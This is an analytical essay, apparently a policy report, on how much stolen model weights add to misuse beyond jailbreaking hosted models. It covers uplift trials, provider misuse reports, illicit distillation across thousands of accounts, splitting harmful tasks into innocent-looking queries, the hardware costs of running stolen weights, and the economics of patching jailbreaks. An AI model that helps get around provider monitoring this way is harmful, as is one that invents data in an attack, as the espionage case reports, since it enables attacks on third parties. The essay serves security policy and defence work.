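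In a chemical exercise, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. The model provided significant uplift, but the plans made with it depended on untested physics and ran into problems of scale that the model couldn't solve. These results fit the bottleneck premise well, since the model helped least with the most physical parts of the work.

Another exercise in the same system card suggests that a model can reduce the specialist knowledge and time needed for planning. Teams of two, each pairing a biologist with a language-model expert, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that producing such plans without AI would take 72.5 working days on average, but the teams took 16 hours. The exercise covered only design,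 so it did not test whether the model can replace practical laboratory skill.

Progress between models is uneven. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, participants in a virology trial made an average of 5.6 critical errors with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. No participant produced a complete protocol.

By September 2026, Anthropic was testing a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it zero. Anthropic's STEM fellows tried to design a harmful agent, but reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

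MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the company for resting so much of its judgement on these exercises, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. With three chemists, one person's opinion can completely change the result.

The exercises also suggest that the form of access matters more for some users than for others. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A jailbreak that lowers accuracy should therefore hinder a novice more than an expert, because the novice may spend weeks following a flawed answer that the expert could correct.

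Despite the gaps in the plans, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, including by providing capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Both findings can be true, because a model can make a difficult project much easier and still leave it too hard for the attacker to succeed.

In its June assessment, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. It thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Such a state may already have laboratories, money and trained staff. Physical obstacles therefore protect least against the attackers best able to steal a model, although those attackers may need its advice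 less.

Laboratory skill may become less of an obstacle for everyone else too. *The WMDP Benchmark* warned in 2024 that automation and outsourcing could make it easier to do laboratory work without owning the equipment. Developers have begun testing this possibility. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory evaluation of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can do on its own, using three benign organisms. The workflow was simulated, so success would not show that the model could run a real laboratory.

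### Hacking and fraud

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, but a lack of skill can still limit attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with safeguards active. The others worked without AI.

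Most of the differences in completion rates between people with and without AI on the three simulated attacks were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. Half of the AI group ran into refusals, and 40 per cent of those people, about a fifth of the group, needed at least three follow-up attempts. An unguarded copy of the model would have spared them those attempts. But the trial didn't include unguarded models, so it can't show whether any of these people would have completed more attacks with one.

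These results show what people achieved with AI assistance, but newer models can do much more of the work themselves. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27 to 59 per cent. In tests on real software and hardware, the model also found and exploited several zero-days, which are flaws the makers don't yet know about.

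A model that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical hacking ability would need little human help. It qualifies if it can find and exploit security flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

The target's defences remain an obstacle, sometimes a strong one. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges on real systems and all of the hardest ones. But the attacker is using the model to get past those defences. In biology, a model can mostly only advise on the physical step, so P depends heavily on the person. In hacking, the model performs the step itself, so anything that weakens or interrupts the model directly lowers the chance of success.

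OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol allows a rough comparison of the two forms of access. The success rate was about 84 per cent without safeguards and 10 per cent for a jailbreak that had to get past them, a difference of 74 points. If each task had also required a physical step that succeeded 5 per cent of the time, the rates would have been 4.2 and 0.5 per cent. The ratio would still be about eight, but the difference would be less than 4 points. The example is artificial, and other jailbreaks did better, but it shows how much protection is lost when an attack can be carried out entirely on computers.

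In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders can adapt to this as well. They point out, as the 2024 work on marginal risk did, that defenders also have automated tools for finding software flaws, and they add that defenders have better access to their own systems. They accept that the change may be painful, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk until somebody helps them prepare. Fixing a flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it, wherever they got their model.

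Fraud also involves few physical steps. A fraudster mainly has to persuade the victim, get past a bank's checks and move the money. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, the cases in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos models. This suggests many criminals can get enough help from hosted models below the top tier, although the company can report only the misuse it detects.

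Bottlenecks therefore do little to limit harm from fraud. The sceptic may still be right that weights add little to the quality of the help, because a fraudulent message can look like an ordinary business email, which a hosted model may write without a jailbreak. A fraudster would have more reason to want the weights to send messages in bulk or to avoid a provider that might notice the fraud.

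## How much do scale and freedom from monitoring add?

An attacker whose jailbreak unlocked everything a model knows would still be working on the provider's servers, where the provider can count and read the requests and close the account. Someone running a copy of the weights avoids these controls, so weights would still offer more scale and secrecy even if the jailbroken model gave identical answers. The best evidence on scale and secrecy is AI companies' own accounts of misuse. These accounts partly support the sceptical view that weights add little, because several groups did an enormous amount of work on hosted models before anyone stopped them.

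### What a provider can see and do

All prompts to a hosted model and all its answers pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can store them, scan them with classifiers and limit how fast an account sends requests. It also knows how the customer pays, where the connection comes from and how heavily the account uses the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how the company uses such signals to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against all of them together. Anthropic can also require suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't.

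Providers can also make a model less useful without telling the user. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect that a customer is copying the model. A company could presumably do the same to a suspected hacker. The agencies also recommended that companies share intelligence with each other and watch for new accounts that immediately go to maximum usage.

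All of this disappears when the model runs on the attacker's own machines, but a bank can still question a payment, and a company's security team can still find an intruder. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, partly by hijacking hotels' guest WiFi. Microsoft had reported the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Such outside detection may be getting harder, because the group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it.

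The provider's monitoring has gaps too, and fraudsters can send messages in bulk without having the weights. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude, a hosted model, to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio profited from it. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts. Providers also agree to keep no record of some customers' prompts, and Anthropic says state-linked researchers have abused these agreements.

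### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

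Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a typical sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing an attack, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. If each review took ten minutes, one person could in principle supervise 6 to 24 such intrusions at once. The number of copies of the model an attacker can run then matters more than the number of skilled people they can hire, so the scale argument is particularly important for hacking.

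The operators had tricked Claude into cooperating and broken the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. The company gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign ran before detection. Claude kept track of work across sessions spanning several days, so the campaign must have lasted at least that long.

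With a copy of the weights, the group could have continued until one of its targets noticed, and Anthropic wouldn't have known whom to warn. But the weights wouldn't have removed every obstacle. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. An unguarded copy would presumably have made the same mistakes.

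Bans also couldn't undo what the group had already achieved. Anthropic saw evidence that the group had passed its access to some networks on to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude.

An attacker can also use somebody else's account. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who stole AI API keys during their intrusions. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. A stolen key gives the attacker computing power at somebody else's expense and leads investigators to the wrong customer first, but the provider can still read the prompts.

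### Copying models through thousands of accounts

Illicit distillation is by far the largest known misuse of hosted models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Many companies legitimately do this with their own models. Anthropic calls distillation "illicit" when someone secretly copies its models on a large scale without permission, usually through fake accounts.

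Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations* covered Anthropic's first disclosure, in February 2026. Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used around 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The September figures were much larger. The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
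|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection, but bans and publicity had not stopped the copying. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek alone made three quarters as many exchanges as the earlier disclosure attributed to all three companies combined.

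Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy programmer's AI agent might also produce. Spreading the work over thousands of accounts keeps each one inconspicuous. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models.

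The NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies have been extracting data from American models since at least late 2024, so the practice had gone on for nearly two years by the time of their advisory. The details of their timeline are less reliable, because they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

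These campaigns are good evidence that attackers don't need weights to work at scale. The companies did an enormous amount of work on Anthropic's hardware, under false names and from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. But most of their requests were for ordinary tasks such as programming and reasoning, so the filters for dangerous subjects had little to block. Millions of requests for help with hacking would have been easier to spot.

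Zhipu's experience supports this distinction. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, but gave up because Fable's stronger cyber safeguards interfered too much. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged both to have weaker safeguards. But the US agencies say that Moonshot still extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

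Distillation also makes API access more like weight access, because the copier gets its own model, which lacks the original's safeguards and which the original provider can't monitor. Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a leading model can help produce dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the exchanges concern those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging copying, and its report gives no measurements for this claim. If the claim is right, a well-funded AI company can get some of the benefits of stealing the weights without stealing them, though a small criminal group is unlikely to train a model on 151 million exchanges.

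### The Russian and Iranian influence accounts

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a fake think tank and a set of fake journalists. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, and that they were the first it had reported at what it considers a high level of impact.

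The Russian campaign, rated 5, mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It dates back to at least May 2026, when the operators claimed to have sent messages from a fake official email address, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators used VPNs to disguise their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Both ran long enough to get results. In internal reports written with ChatGPT, the operatives said that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians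 using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write to their superiors, though they also used it to create fake leaked documents. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with its models. Much of what their think tank published was original research by people it had recruited in Latin America, who apparently had no idea that they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

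Better AI would probably have done little for this campaign. A private copy would have helped the operators mainly by keeping their work secret, since they described it in detail to a service that their adversary could read. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts that in August an investigation of AI-written posts had led the company to a much larger Russian operation, which reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI passed information about both campaigns to the authorities.

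OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the operators had an alternative to ChatGPT. A user asked ChatGPT to plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The operation apparently went ahead anyway, as part of a wider effort that used mostly Chinese models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI had no control over those models.

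None of these cases shows what share of misuse providers catch, because a company can't count the accounts it never noticed.

### Harmful work in innocent-looking pieces

A provider may see every request and still not recognise what the attacker is doing. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, the kind of question many people ask for harmless reasons.

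Brown and colleagues measured how much an attacker can gain by splitting a harmful task into parts. Their attacker has a weak model with no safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model turns the task into questions that look innocent, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. They tested this on 50 biology questions that guarded models usually refused and the weak model couldn't reliably answer.

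GPT-5 answered about 1 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Conventional jailbreaks raised this to under 20 per cent, and splitting the questions raised it to about half. Splitting helped most with well-guarded models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was easier to jailbreak, it worked slightly less well than the best jailbreak.

The test allows a rough comparison with having weights. The researchers kept only questions on which three strong models without extensive safeguards agreed, and treated the agreed answer as correct, so a similarly strong unguarded model should get nearly all of them right. An attacker who splits questions for GPT-5 gets about half. Splitting therefore recovered much of the refused help but also missed much of it. Two of the three models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, had published weights, and an attacker with enough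 hardware could have used them instead of GPT-5. The test used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure how well splitting would work on a long project.

Brown and colleagues suggest that providers judge a user's requests together over time rather than one by one. They call the approach promising, but it requires the provider to know which requests come from the same person. Alibaba and Moonshot each used thousands of accounts to copy Claude, so a determined organisation could also spread its requests across many accounts, or across companies. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding people who used several AI models. In one case, a campaign that was probably Russian used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models.

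Someone with the weights of a strong model can give it the whole problem, including its purpose, and let it work out the steps instead of splitting the problem up themselves. This saves effort and avoids the errors that arise when a weak model has to plan the work and combine the answers. It saves the most effort on complicated projects, and almost none for someone with only two or three innocent-sounding questions.

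### The thief's hardware bill

The sceptic can reply that a hosted model runs on the provider's computers. A customer pays per request and shares the hardware with thousands of others, while a thief has to find enough hardware to run the whole model.

Take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Storing each one in 4 bits, or half a byte, is a common way to shrink a model for use:

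2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

To run at a useful speed, the model needs that much memory on accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 17.5 of them. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the thief needs three servers, or 24 chips in total. That leaves about 520 gigabytes for the working memory that each conversation requires.

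Rental prices vary with demand and contract length, so the table uses three round prices per chip per hour, including the $4 from the above estimate of gpt-oss's training cost.

| Price per chip per hour | 24 chips for an hour | For 30 days | For a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $48 | about $35,000 | about $420,000 |
| $4 | $96 | about $69,000 | about $840,000 |
| $8 | $192 | about $138,000 | about $1.7 million |

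At $4, a five-hour session with the model would cost an attacker $480, which wouldn't deter many people who had gone to the trouble of obtaining the weights. A successful criminal group could afford a month's use, and a state could afford it easily.

Large volumes are more expensive. If one set of 24 chips can handle one exchange per second, matching Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day would take about 35 sets, or 840 chips, and cost roughly $80,000 a day. The real figure could be much lower with good software or much higher with long documents. Stealing the weights removes the provider's usage limits, but the attacker can still run only as much as they can afford. Criminals with a stolen API key don't have to pay for the chips. Renting 24 chips for the three weeks that the ShinyHunters-linked group used its stolen key would have cost about $48,000.

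The need for hardware therefore limits scale most and secrecy least, since a single copy can provide secrecy. A state or large company that already owns thousands of chips can have both scale and secrecy.

### Know-how and the trail

A file of weights also needs software to run it. Developers of open-weight models normally publish what users need, but a thief who takes only the weights of a secret model may have to work out how its parts fit together. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online forum discussion, commenters disagreed about how hard this would be. One pointed out that the file lists the size of each block of numbers and often gives it a helpful name. Another estimated that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was. The same commenter compared this to the effort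 of getting Google's Gemma to work properly, even with a paper describing the model and a faulty version of the code.

Both ends of that range are guesses. The same commenter thought the scenario unrealistic, since thieves who can reach the weights can probably take important parts of the code too. A thief would still need engineers who can run a very large model across several servers. More skilled engineers would lower the bill, because efficient software gets more answers from each chip.

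A thief could try to recover the cost by selling access to other people. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that this would be profitable, even for a state such as Russia, because the original company has more chips and lower costs. Selling access would also reveal the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond to a secret phrase in a distinctive way, then try the phrase on any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. A thief who wants secrecy therefore has to keep the group of users small.

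Renting hardware creates its own records. The rental company knows who paid, how many chips they used and when, and investigators can ask for this information later. But the company normally has no reason to read the prompts, and an order for 24 chips looks like one from any small AI business. The attacker can also rent through a shell company. Anthropic says that MiniMax set one up, with no obvious links to itself, to resell access to American models.

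These rental records still reveal much less than a provider's logs. They may show that somebody ran a large model for a month, but not what the model did. An attacker who owns the hardware leaves no rental records. Anyone with a good graphics card can run a small open-weight model this way, but a model of 2.8 trillion parameters requires a small data centre.

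## Do jailbreaks get fixed while stolen weights last?

A provider that can read its customers' prompts can find a jailbreak in them and change the filters on its servers so that the jailbreak stops working for everyone. Nobody can do this to a copy of the weights on a thief's machines. Someone who doubts that stolen weights add much can reply that attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, and that a stolen model soon loses its lead over models anyone can download.

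### How a provider closes a jailbreak

A company may learn of a jailbreak from an outside researcher, its own tests or strange traffic. Its staff then reproduce it, judge how dangerous it is and often train a classifier to recognise it. The hard part is blocking variations on the jailbreak without also blocking harmless requests that resemble it.

The June 2026 repair of Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks, in more than 99 per cent of cases, the technique Amazon's researchers had reported. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Users got the model back 19 days after the suspension, but the repair may have been much quicker. The government had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it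 kept the model offline until the government lifted the order.

The jailbreak was also mild, at least by Anthropic's account. Every other model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. Yet the jailbreak led to the shutdown of a flagship model and involved the US government, so it isn't a good guide to how quickly companies fix other jailbreaks.

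Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for hacking jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. Anthropic can raise the rating if it has no quick fix, so it evidently expects some repairs to take a long time. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start putting preliminary fixes in place as soon as it confirms the severity.

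In November, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by AI companies, proposed a rating system with similar criteria (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared scale should help companies decide what to fix first, though it doesn't make any fix easier. The Forum also runs a system for sharing threat information among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This could help one company close a jailbreak that another has discovered. xAI and the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models are not members.

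### Why companies don't hear about many jailbreaks

There don't seem to be good figures for how long jailbreaks usually take to fix. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect jailbreak reports and publish how long each developer takes to fix them. They write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, the slow part is often getting the information to the developer.

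They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But a researcher has to be accepted first and sign a nondisclosure agreement that still applies after the company has fixed the flaw. The company grades the report against criteria the researcher can't see. Some researchers would rather publish their findings on social media, where criminals can read them too.

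These agreements may also leave other companies exposed, because a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn others whose models it also works on. Anthropic has a newer programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. It doesn't pay, but anyone can take part without signing a nondisclosure agreement, and participants can tell other affected companies.

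Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Even Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers, says companies dispute how severe findings are and set their own timetables for fixing them. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better reporting channels, but they quote the companies' own terms in their complaint about nondisclosure agreements.

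Publishing a jailbreak doesn't guarantee a fix either. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI used an old public jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It worked for anyone with API access, so DeepSeek had not blocked it even on servers it controlled.

### What share of the time does a jailbreak work?

The sceptic accepts that a single jailbreak may not last long. But AISI found new universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, so a skilled attacker can expect to find another. The important measure is therefore the share of time the attacker has at least one working jailbreak.

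If a jailbreak works for L days before the provider closes it, and the attacker then needs S days to find the next one, the attacker has access for L / (L + S) of the time. With an illustrative L of 10 and S of 20, that is a third of the time. Over 120 days, the attacker can use the model for 40 days, while someone with the weights can use it for all 120.

The table shows how much this depends on the two numbers, all of which are invented.

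| A jailbreak lasts | Finding the next takes | Share of time with access | Days of access out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 33% | 40 |
| 10 days | 1 day | 91% | 109 |
| 1 day | 20 days | 5% | 6 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% | 60 |

The share depends only on the ratio of L to S, so a provider that halves its repair time gains nothing if attackers also learn to search twice as fast. AISI's specialists needed a little over seven hours to jailbreak one leading model in 2025, so people with their skill might get close to the 91 per cent in the second row if repairs took ten days. A novice who must wait for someone to publish a jailbreak may be closer to the third row.

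A well-organised attacker can have access for more of the time than the formula suggests by searching for the next jailbreak while the current one still works. If jailbreaks last 10 days and searches take 20, this raises the share of time with access from a third to a half. Two people searching separately would find a jailbreak every 10 days on average, which could be enough for continuous access if they keep spares. But a fix that blocks a whole class of jailbreaks might make the spares useless too.

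The attacker can also use several hosted models. Suppose three models would do the job equally well, and a jailbreak for each works a third of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works on a given day is then 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. But if only one model is good enough, the attacker has access only a third of the time.

L also depends on how the attacker behaves. Heavy use tends to shorten a jailbreak's life, but the provider may never notice one used for only a single question.

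### One answer and a long campaign

Someone who wants a single answer needs only one open window. With the 10-day and 20-day figures, a person who starts on a random day has a one-in-three chance of getting the answer at once, and otherwise waits up to 20 days. The average wait is about a week (two thirds of 10 days, or 6.7). Having the weights would save this person that week, which hardly matters for a project that takes months.

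A campaign that needs the model for 60 days would take 160 days with jailbreaks, because it would require six 10-day windows with five 20-day gaps between them. An attacker with the weights could finish in 60 days. If the work can wait, the attacker using jailbreaks loses only the extra 100 days.

Hackers often can't pause an attack safely. An intruder who loses the model halfway through may have to leave the target's network unattended for three weeks while the target's security team looks for signs of a break-in. If the defenders have a 20 per cent chance of removing the intruder during each gap, the intruder's chance of surviving all five gaps is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. That estimate is probably too low for a skilled team, which could work by hand or switch to a weaker model during the gaps. A group that relies on the model for almost everything has fewer ways to keep working without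 it.

### What a thief gets to keep

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes publishing a dangerous model's weights as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Theft is just as irreversible, although the thief may keep the copy private.

Protections built into the weights would stay with a stolen copy, but a little fine-tuning can often undo them. A developer that later invents a stronger protection can add it to its next model, but not to copies already stolen.

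Later discoveries can help a thief who has copied the weights, but they can't make the copy less useful. If researchers publish a better way to fine-tune models or better software for running them as agents, the thief can try it on the old weights and keep the result only if it works better. Someone jailbreaking a hosted model also benefits from some of these discoveries, but the provider can use new research on defences against them.

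A stolen copy stops improving unless the thief trains it further, while the hosted model's successors keep getting better. Someone who can jailbreak each new release will eventually have access to a stronger model than the stolen one. The thief can try to jailbreak the new releases too, so having the copy is never a disadvantage, but it may become worth very little.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its lead

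A stolen model gives its holder an advantage over other people only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks.

The four-month lead amounted to an average gap of 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lead had grown slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at around three months. A stolen model loses its lead even if this gap never closes, because open-weight models keep improving while it stays the same.

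After that estimate, the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. F5 Labs (2026) reports that K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, six points above the next open-weight model but below Claude Fable 5. According to the US agencies, Moonshot extracted data from Fable 5 to train K3, so large-scale copying through an API probably helps open-weight models catch up. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs as much hardware as a stolen model of that size.

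The lead seems to last longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, when the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. AISI estimated four to seven months in July, but it used different tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap has grown. AISI also cautioned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the big jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

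These lags limit how much a theft can add. If an open-weight model catches up after four months, or about 120 days, the thief has 120 days with a better model than anyone can download. The illustrative attacker whose jailbreaks work a third of the time can use the same model for 40 of those days, so the theft adds 80 days of access. With a lag of six and a half months, or about 195 days, jailbreaks give the attacker 65 days of access and the theft adds 130.

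The thief's lead also depends on the date of the theft. If the lag is four months from a model's release, a thief who takes the weights two months after release has about two months of lead left. A thief who takes them two months before release has about six months, and for the first two there is no hosted version to jailbreak.

Models with equal scores on an index can differ in their ability at a particular harmful task, so a stolen model could keep its lead in one field after open-weight models catch up on average. It would also stay valuable for longer if the developers of open-weight models stopped publishing their best models. A stolen model that has lost its lead is still dangerous, even if it adds little to what anyone can download.

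### Software flaws get patched, but biology doesn't

What an attacker learns from a model can also lose value. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else knew about the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects it.

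A flaw stays useful to attackers until people install the fix, though, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes for the core of Windows, without seeing the source code. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the Windows attacks took about 5.7 hours to produce.

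Many organisations can't install a fix in that time. They have to test it first to check that it won't crash their systems, and installing it may mean shutting those systems down. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't yet fixed, according to Axios.

The Firefox and Windows flaws became public after the model's training data ended, so a stolen model wouldn't become useless just because software had changed. An attacker could give it each new fix and ask it to write an attack. But a model with a similar ability soon became available for download. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. By then, someone who wanted to attack unpatched browsers had much less reason to steal a leading model.

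Defenders can also use newer models to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Once they have fixed everything a newer model can find, an old stolen model will find little there. It remains useful against the many organisations that never check or update their systems.

Biological knowledge loses value more slowly. A correct laboratory procedure from 2026 will probably still be correct in 2030. Governments can develop vaccines, improve surveillance and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but these measures take longer than a software fix. A model good enough to help with a biological attack could therefore remain dangerous for years after newer models overtake it.

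This makes irreversibility a more serious concern in biology, but it doesn't always give the attacker a reason to steal weights. A person who gets the procedure through one jailbreak also keeps it permanently, even if the provider later fixes the jailbreak. The weights are more useful if the attacker needs to ask new questions over many months as experiments fail. How long the stolen weights' lead lasts in biology is uncertain, because the estimates from AISI and Epoch AI cover hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

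### Do the months of delay help defenders?

The usual argument for carefully guarding a leading model's weights, even if open-weight models reach the same level within months, is that defenders can use those months to prepare. AISI calls the lag a window in which people with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic followed this idea when it gave Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to a small group of partners for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards.

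Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the best closed models are well behaved and about six months ahead, they can warn people about dangerous open-weight models that might try to take control, and help people prepare. For crimes by human users, the argument depends more on governments reacting after the first serious incidents. The essay predicts that, because hacking happens constantly, early attacks with AI will cause enough alarm for governments to act before the damage becomes catastrophic.

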